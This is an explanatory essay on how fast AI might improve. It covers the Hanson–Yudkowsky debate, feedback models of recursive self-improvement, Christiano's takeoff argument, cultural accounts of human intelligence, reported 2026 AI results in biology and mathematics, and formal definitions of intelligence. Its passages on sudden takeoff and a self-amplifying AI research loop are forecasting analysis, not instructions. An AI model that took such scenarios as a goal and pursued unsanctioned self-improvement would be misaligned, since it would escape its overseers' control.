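In the top row, there is about a 26% chance that both insights arrive within five years, and a 9% chance that at least one is still missing after twenty. Someone who thinks only a few insights are missing should therefore give a wide range of dates, as McCarthy did. When thousands are missing, good and bad luck average out, so progress should look like a smooth trend that forecasters can extend.

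But the narrow spread in the lower rows depends on knowing k. Hanson's "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, which at 100 a year would take 20 or 90 years. Lenat faced the same uncertainty about k with Cyc. Real insights are also not independent, since one discovery often makes the next easier, and a growing field makes more of them each year.

### How the predictions turned out

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky put numbers or dates on most of his claims, so anyone who scores the debate has to decide what they meant. A fair test is whose view would have better prepared a reader for what happened. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, which he dismissed and Hanson admired, and on simulated brains, which Hanson thought slightly more likely than AI programmed by people to arrive first.

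Hanson's view of compute has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky consistently argued that algorithms mattered more, and guessed that with the right program a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously". AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the present wave of deep learning, roughly fit this description. Its makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Until about 2020, the compute used in large training runs doubled roughly every six months. Yudkowsky later attributed this reliance on compute to the limits of the researchers, rather than to anything basic about computer science. He may be right, but if so, no success with large computers could count against his view.

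Other arguments support his view better. Researchers given today's chips in 2008 would still have had to invent the networks that run on them, whereas with today's papers they might have got quite far on the computers they had. Running a trained model also takes far less compute than training it, and by 2023 people were running modest language models on laptops. Those models were much weaker than the largest ones, though, and a laptop could not have trained them.

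The size of the algorithmic gains also supports Yudkowsky. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match the prediction error of the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when the model was released, and 2026. But if a gain like this comes from many small steps, it fits Hanson's view of progress.

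The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provides a step-by-step record of progress. The Decoder, a news site, reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast, an average of 4.4% each. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, estimated that each 1% took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate the whole gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three person-years. Hanson expected progress to look like this, but the contestants started from a network design that somebody else had invented.

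Hanson was also mostly right that AI designs would converge. In 2008 every AI project seemed to have its own architecture, and Yudkowsky thought this would stop AIs from sharing knowledge or improvements. He argued that even two AIs with the same architecture would each form their own concepts, so their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. Hanson replied that most new technologies start in many forms and then settle on a few. One network design, the transformer, has since become standard for text and common for images and speech, so an improvement in one field often helps in others.

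Sharing what a particular model has learned is harder. Engineers can combine two networks by averaging their connection strengths, but this generally works only if both started as copies of the same partly trained network. Developers can also train one model on another's output, but they often train a new model from scratch and discard the old one, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky has claimed more credit on simplicity than the debate supports. He later said that Hanson's view left no room for anything as general as GPT-3. GPT-3 does have a fairly simple design and a wide range of abilities, but during the debate Yudkowsky predicted only the wide range, saying that an AI able to do biology research as people do could also learn many other jobs. In 2021 he granted that deep learning had scaled and generalised faster and earlier than he had told Hanson it would.

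How simple a design is and how many insights it took are separate questions. A few principles explain how to steer a rocket, but rockets are still complicated machines, and a short program can be the result of many years of failed attempts.

### AlphaGo Zero against language models

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI would need the knowledge that people have built up over centuries. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games. It worked like this:

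1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to who actually won.
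5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

In about 25 hours of training, one version went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to slightly better than the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that the program used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. He thought this fit his view much better than Hanson's. Hanson answered that it was only a small piece of evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

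Go is also unusually well suited to this method. A computer can play millions of games quickly, and the rules determine who won each one. For StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponent does, DeepMind's program started by imitating human players. Language models depend far more heavily on human content, because they learn from text that people wrote. They are also useful for many more kinds of work than AlphaGo Zero, so they are stronger evidence about general intelligence, and on this question they support Hanson's view.

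The two methods have since become less separate. Developers first train language models on human text, then let them practise on problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Human content therefore does not have to limit what these models can do. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in 2011, when he imagined an AI that would quickly absorb what it needed from the internet. If an AI can acquire human knowledge that easily, that knowledge may give its human owners little protection against competition, even if it is essential.

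### Byrnes and the undiscovered core

Some people still hold the few-insights view in a form close to Yudkowsky's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover, and that language models will not lead to AI far beyond human ability. He expects a different kind of AI, far more powerful and needing far less compute, to appear suddenly and surprise the world.

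*Foom & Doom 1* offers the human brain as proof that such a core exists. It describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as about 100 million similar units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit in the genome, yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

Byrnes expects so little warning because of how such an AI would learn. A language model gets much of its ability early on by imitating people. An AI that learned as the brain does would start from almost nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did, so most of the research would be over before it did anything impressive. From then on, Byrnes guesses, it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to make it far better than people at nearly everything. By his reckoning, the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research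 between the same two points.

Even if intelligence has a simple core, the last stage of developing it may not be short. One could explain most of how a modern language model works in about 30 pages, but researchers needed many years to develop one. The first version of a brain-like algorithm might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain does, and making it more efficient would take time. Developers would probably also combine early versions with language models to get useful products sooner, which would make progress more gradual.

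The brain's gradual evolution does not imply that AI progress will be gradual. Evolution keeps changes that are useful at the time, so it must have built the brain from parts that each helped a little, but engineers who copy the brain need not add the parts in the same order. Someone who rebuilds a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place, even though inventors arrived at it through a series of cruder engines that all worked.

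Critics could also ask why nobody has found the core, given how much money it would be worth. Byrnes answers that people sometimes miss profitable ideas for years, such as putting wheels on suitcases. This shows only that an overlooked core is possible. Since he expects few signs in advance, steady progress in language models hardly counts against his forecast. It would count against his forecast if a brain-like AI became impressive but then took thousands of person-years to improve much further.

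### When improvements feed back

The calculation of waiting times assumed that insights arrive at a constant rate. If AI starts to supply some of them, the rate will rise as AI improves. Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key question is how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved abilities to work on itself.

He introduced the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same average and no delay,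 the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of AI improvement also depends on both how much each round yields and how long it takes.

In Yudkowsky's pessimistic case, an AI's ability grows only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. For example, 1,000 units of work would give it 6.908 units of ability. Adding those 6.908 units to its work would raise its ability only to 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing.

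A simple formula covers a wider range of cases:

dA/dt = c × A^p

A is the quality of AI's algorithms, dA/dt is how fast they improve, and c sets the unit of time (choosing the unit so that c is 1 leaves dA/dt = A^p). The exponent p measures the strength of the feedback. If A is 1% higher, improvement is about p% faster. In the table, A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10% a year:

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
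|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | Infinite |

When p is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a doubling every 6.9 years in this example. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At 1.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 20 years. AI can't actually double infinitely many times, so p would have to fall before then.

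Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite itself would be in the accelerating case. He believed Hanson expected growth to remain roughly exponential at a faster rate, but warned that Hanson had not confirmed this. They could go on disagreeing for a long time, because even the highest and lowest figures in the first row, after five years, differ by only 14%.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

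AI companies now use their own models in research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit whole files on their own. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, but not how much AI speeds up their progress.

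Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about four times from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both productivity figures are self-reported, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. When METR examined the NanoGPT speedrun, coding agents had made only small contributions to it, but METR's test started from a March 2026 record, so the result may not apply to newer models.

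Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI gets more research done, and more research produces better algorithms. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The strength of the whole loop is the product of three numbers:

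- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the effort going into research has also roughly tripled. The ratio of these growth rates is 1.
- **The effect of AI on research.** Since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9%, or 0.09.
- **The effect of algorithms on AI.** Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index.

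Multiplying these gives about 0.6, and the acceleration sustains itself only if the product is above 1. At 0.6, a 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to another of about 6%, then 3%, then 2%, and so on until the effect died out. To reach 1, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

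The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. The paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 2.5-fold a year, for basic training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year for the whole process. If the figure were tenfold and the rest stayed the same, the threshold would be about 7%, and the present 9% would already exceed it. At 2.5-fold, the threshold would be about 18%. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

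Even a strong loop could stall. Companies use much of their compute for experiments, including, by one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If AI comes up with ideas faster than anyone can test them, experiments will limit the rate of progress. AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps of training each use half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. It could never become more than twice as efficient unless the other step improved too. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Hanson made a similar point in 2008, writing that storms of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

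A loop could also be strong in AI research but weak elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become very good at tasks with easily checked results, such as making a program run faster, without improving as much at most other work. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate, but economic growth might not.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations whose improvements can help one another. In this model, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that AI will improve explosively, and Hanson right that this will happen across many projects that share their improvements.

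## Whether human intelligence lies in brains or in culture

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that one or two advantages in architecture might let an AI outcompete the rest of the world. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about seven million years ago, and their brains have the same main parts. Yet humans have built cities and nuclear weapons, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. If a small change in the brain caused this difference, a small change in the design of an AI might have a similar effect. But if most of the difference comes from knowledge that people have built up over thousands of generations, human evolution supports a different forecast.

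### The argument from chimpanzees

Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little practical difference. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Yudkowsky's view that the second brought language, mathematics and spaceships. A developer who keeps enlarging a neural network might likewise see several modest improvements and then a transformative one.

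The essay also tries to estimate how quickly this could happen. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, and the same share of AI's history since the mid-1950s is about one year. The essay rightly calls this comparison forced, because AI need not develop at the same relative speed as evolution did.

Estimating from compute gives a slightly less arbitrary figure. Suppose an AI as capable as a chimpanzee needs a network three times as large to match a person. Under the training recipe used for Chinchilla, it would also need three times as much text, and so nine times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase would take about 19 months. But this treats a network's parameters as equivalent to the connections in a brain, and Yudkowsky himself rejected such comparisons when Ajeya Cotra used them.

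His case rests on more than size. He also expects someone to find a missing principle of intelligence, much as the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all instead of making a failed plane's wings four times as wide.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the most influential answer in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the real thing, and that a slightly worse AGI would already transform the economy. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with a little under 3% now. Neither doubling has happened, so nobody can judge yet whether the prediction was right.

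He admits that chimpanzees are an awkward case for his view. He answers that evolution selected them for surviving and reproducing, which takes only some of the abilities needed for technology, science or accumulating culture. A simple change that would have made them much better at technology could therefore go unused until it happened to help them survive. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they should find such changes early, and AI should become more useful fairly steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument.

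*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When the company finally opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. But a company that cared much about profit would have opened one sooner.

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but those brains turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power plants. He granted that generality should develop somewhat differently when people are selecting for it, but he did not think this showed that something almost as general as a person, with a fraction of the impact, had to come first.

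A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* narrows the disagreement to whether developers will overlook simple changes to AI comparable to those that would make chimpanzees better at culture. Such changes to chimpanzees probably exist, since humans evolved.

AI researchers have overlooked some large, easy gains. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised a model's accuracy on one set from 17.7% to 78.7%. OpenAI had released the first model of that family two years earlier. By Christiano's argument, such gains should be rare. However, this one didn't give anyone a lasting lead, because everyone could copy it at once. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

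### Knowledge that no one person worked out

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks it is a mistake to look for the secret of human success in individual brains. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but eating manioc prepared that way for years can poison a person. An intelligent newcomer would have good reason to skip the extra steps. The people who follow them do so because earlier generations did, not because they know the chemistry.

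Researchers use the term "cumulative culture" for the process in which people repeatedly modify what they inherit and keep the improvements. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, describes this as "cultural ratcheting". In 2019, Derex and colleagues tested whether cumulative culture requires understanding. They asked chains of five people to adjust weights on a wheel so that it rolled down a track faster, and each person saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve.

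In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich extended this from techniques to inventions. They argued that most inventions come from luck, from recombining existing ideas and from small improvements, so a society's inventiveness depends less on its geniuses than on how well ideas move around. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three things that affect this:

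- sociality, meaning how many people can learn from one another
- transmission fidelity, meaning how accurately they copy
- diversity, meaning how much their ideas and habits differ

This account still requires brains that can copy well. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports a simulation in which brains and social learning evolve together. When social learning was already widespread, cumulative culture appeared under many conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When the simulated animals started out learning mostly alone, which is more plausible, the accuracy had to be nearly 100%. If that is right, a modest change in the brain could have started the process, and culture could have produced most of the later gains. Yudkowsky's sudden threshold and Henrich's slow accumulation would then both be part of the explanation.

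### Comparing children with apes

Herrmann and colleagues tested the idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, comparing quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or understanding their intentions.

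Herrmann and colleagues compared children, chimpanzees and orangutans on physical and social tasks. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and the apes 33% to 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, which give them access to everything their group knows.

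The primatologist Frans de Waal and three colleagues objected in 2008 that the test favoured the children, because they were tested by a member of their own species and the apes were not. This could explain part of the social gap, but not why the children had no lead on the physical tasks. The children's age is a bigger difficulty, because their brains were still growing while some of the chimpanzees were adults. Equal scores at two and a half therefore don't show that an adult human without culture would reason about objects no better than a chimpanzee, and nobody can ethically run an experiment to find out.

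### Whether more people means better technology

Henrich had published a mathematical model of the link between population and skill in 2004. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. A typical learner falls short by an amount a, but results vary, with a spread b, and a few learners do better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

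change = −a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

The more people there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. A skill survives only if N is at least e^(a/b − 0.577), which rises steeply with how hard the skill is to copy:

| Difficulty of copying, a/b | People needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 11 | 33,600 |

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He estimated that about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and argued that the population had been too small to keep difficult skills such as making bone tools.

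Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected this use of the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They objected that the model assumes learners can find and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. If children copy their own parents instead, the term with N drops out, so population size makes no difference to average skill. They also argued that most studies of hunter-gatherers had found no link between population and the complexity of their tools, and that archaeologists' estimates of ancient populations were too uncertain to test for one.

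Henrich and several colleagues replied that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a count of one ethnic group does not measure. Experiments also supported them. In 2013 Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design fishing nets on a computer, and the larger groups kept the difficult design more reliably. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it explains Tasmania. Vaesen and colleagues' objections don't affect the manioc example, since knowledge can accumulate without depending closely on population. But they do weaken any forecast that assumes a larger population, of people or of AIs, will invent faster.

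### Two phases, or one

If people owe their abilities mainly to accumulated culture, a machine that can read should improve quickly at first, because it can absorb in months what took thousands of years to discover. Once it has absorbed most of what people have written, it has to discover new things, as people do, and progress should slow. On this view, the rapid gains of language models so far are a poor guide to the next decade.

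In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope uses culture to argue that AI should not repeat the human leap. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Humans pulled ahead once they could pass their knowledge on. AI developers face no such barrier, because they train models on other people's knowledge from the start. Richard Ngo had reached much the same conclusion before his debate with Yudkowsky. The argument may have a gap, because current models seldom retain what they work out during use, and fixing that might still produce a jump in capability.

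The collective-brain account also gives a reason to expect fast AI progress. A company can run thousands of identically trained copies of a model, and they can exchange messages far faster than people. The copies would do very well on fidelity and sociality but badly on diversity, since they are likely to overlook the same ideas.

Henrich's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the number of copies alone. With perfect copying, a is zero and the gain per generation is b × (0.577 + ln N). Going from a thousand copies to a million less than doubles this gain, from 7.5b to 14.4b, and b may be small if the copies are alike. But a "generation" could last hours instead of decades, so a cultural conception of intelligence does not by itself imply slow progress.

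### A cultural technology, or a normal one

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans stated the strongest form of the cultural conception in their *Science* paper *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argued that people should stop treating large models as intelligent agents and instead compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, omitting much of the detail, and anyone can use it without meeting them. A language model does something similar with text. On this view, language models could change society as much as print did, without becoming minds that compete with people.

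Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, had some experimental support. In 2023 she and two colleagues asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a choice of objects such as a ruler and a teapot. Rulers and compasses often appear together in writing, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Most children chose the teapot. Several models did much worse, but GPT-4 came fairly close to the children, which already suggested that the limit might not last.

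In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used economics to reach a compatible forecast. They think people today are more powerful than their distant ancestors because of technology, not biology, so comparing AI's intelligence with a human brain's misses what matters. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, with the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous.

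*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, pointed out that doctors, lawyers and officials had taken up chatbots quickly, often before their employers had rules for them. In the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, most of the acceleration comes from AI research inside one company, which need not wait for hospitals or courts to adopt AI.

Later that year, writers from both sides published a joint statement. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until very strong AGI existed, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their remaining disagreement was therefore largely about whether it would arrive soon, which depends on how well AI can both absorb existing knowledge and produce new knowledge.

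### An enzyme that someone already knew

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes how agents running on Claude searched 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Ordinary search software finds only features that its designers specified in advance. Claude read the DNA directly and noticed an odd pattern of repeats beside one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years for one person.

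Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript about the systems. He suspected that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them.

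Mestre's claim to have found the systems first is fairly well supported. The reporters examined his messages and figures, another scientist said that many in the field knew of the systems, and a 2023 patent filing covers the enzymes. His suspicion about training is not well supported, and he accepts that the result could be coincidence and that nobody can tell without a closer look at what the agents did. If Claude had absorbed his work, the cultural view would easily explain the result. If it had not, the agents independently found something that specialists had also thought worth years of study.

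Either way, they completed only the first step. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, cites a biologist's post saying that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. In October, Scripps News reported that Anthropic's researchers still had not worked out what their cluster does, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the work. More reading cannot answer that question, so progress depends on laboratory experiments, much as the two-phase forecast predicts.

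### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is a harder test for the cultural view, because a proof needs no laboratory. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that already existed, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts, and a cultural technology should be good at that. But in May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that other researchers have already built on the result.

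On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a larger release of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and that most results each took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something publishable on about one in eleven problems.

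OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The 0.4% rate includes only errors found that quickly.

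A better guide is the share of main results with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) put it at about 42%. Lean can show that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or valuable.

The most thoroughly checked result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Armstrong and colleagues had used this problem as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean code, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard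 statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

The certificate does not show who had the ideas. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he had steered the research towards a promising approach. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he was giving away credit that he could have kept. Even if human guidance contributed a lot, the proof is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only pass on what people already know.

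It counts less against Muthukrishna and Henrich, who hold that people invent largely by recombining ideas too. A model that has read every branch of mathematics is well placed to do so. Progress also did not slow when the models had to produce new results, at least in a field where developers can train them on answers that a computer checks.

People still have to learn what the machines have found. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, and that the work had produced over 250,000 pages. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this learning to be slow. AI may speed it up too. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, but that file is for a computer to check, and mathematicians still need an explanation they can follow.

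## One general capacity or many separate skills

AI systems have produced hundreds of new results in mathematics, while the agents that found an unusual enzyme could not work out what it does. This difference may reflect a single general ability that has advanced further in one field than in the other, or it may reflect unrelated skills, in which case success at proofs is little evidence of ability in biology. If the skills are unrelated, the question "when will AI reach human level?" may not have an answer.

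### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that this disagreement runs through the whole field, although researchers seldom state it. Intelligence realists believe one universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists reject all three claims and think each kind of intelligence makes sense only in the surroundings where it developed. They consider it meaningless, for example, to rank the navigation of migrating birds against the social skills of elephants.

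One of the paper's examples is desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This method would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks would work better. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists answer that ants and people use different means to solve the same problem, finding a path under uncertainty. Pluralists object that "path planning" is a description people impose on the ant.

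The realist answer is fairly good but limited. One could build robots that use each method and count how often they get home from a desert and from a forest, but the counts would not produce a single ranking of the methods until someone decided how much each place matters.

Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism also has a drawback. If every strategy that keeps a species alive is intelligent in its own way, nearly every living thing is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would then do better to ask other questions about a system, such as how dangerous it is to others.

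To place a piece of research, Oldenburg and colleagues offer a rubric with eight rows. These five matter most for forecasts:

| | Realist | Mixed | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | One score across many fields | Separate scores and an overall ranking | Separate tests with no total |
| **Comparisons** | "X is more intelligent than Y" | "X is more intelligent at this task" | No comparisons between different kinds of system |
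| **Scaling curves** | Progress towards AGI | Progress with gaps | Better results on particular tests |
| **Failures** | Engineering problems that more data or scale may fix | Some of each | Signs of a basic mismatch with human thinking |
| **Risks** | AGI | AGI and present harms | Present harms in particular settings |

They describe the two views as ends of a spectrum, and a person can hold different positions on different rows. For example, someone might believe in a single underlying process but test each skill separately because nobody has a workable universal test.

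### A formula for general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave realism its most exact form. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions.
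- μ is an environment, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
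- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also reward it. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

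The measure ranks Deep Blue very low. Deep Blue would earn high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and the program can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats whatever has worked best.

A toy case with three environments shows how much depends on the weights. The rewards and program lengths here are invented:

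| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Length and weight, machine 1 | Length and weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing coins | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| Maze | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 2 bits, 0.25 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 bit, 0.5 |

With the first reference machine, the scores are:

- A: (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.4) + (0.125 × 0.2) = 0.575
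- B: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.7) + (0.125 × 0.8) = 0.525

With the second, they are:

- A: (0.125 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3125
- B: (0.125 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6375

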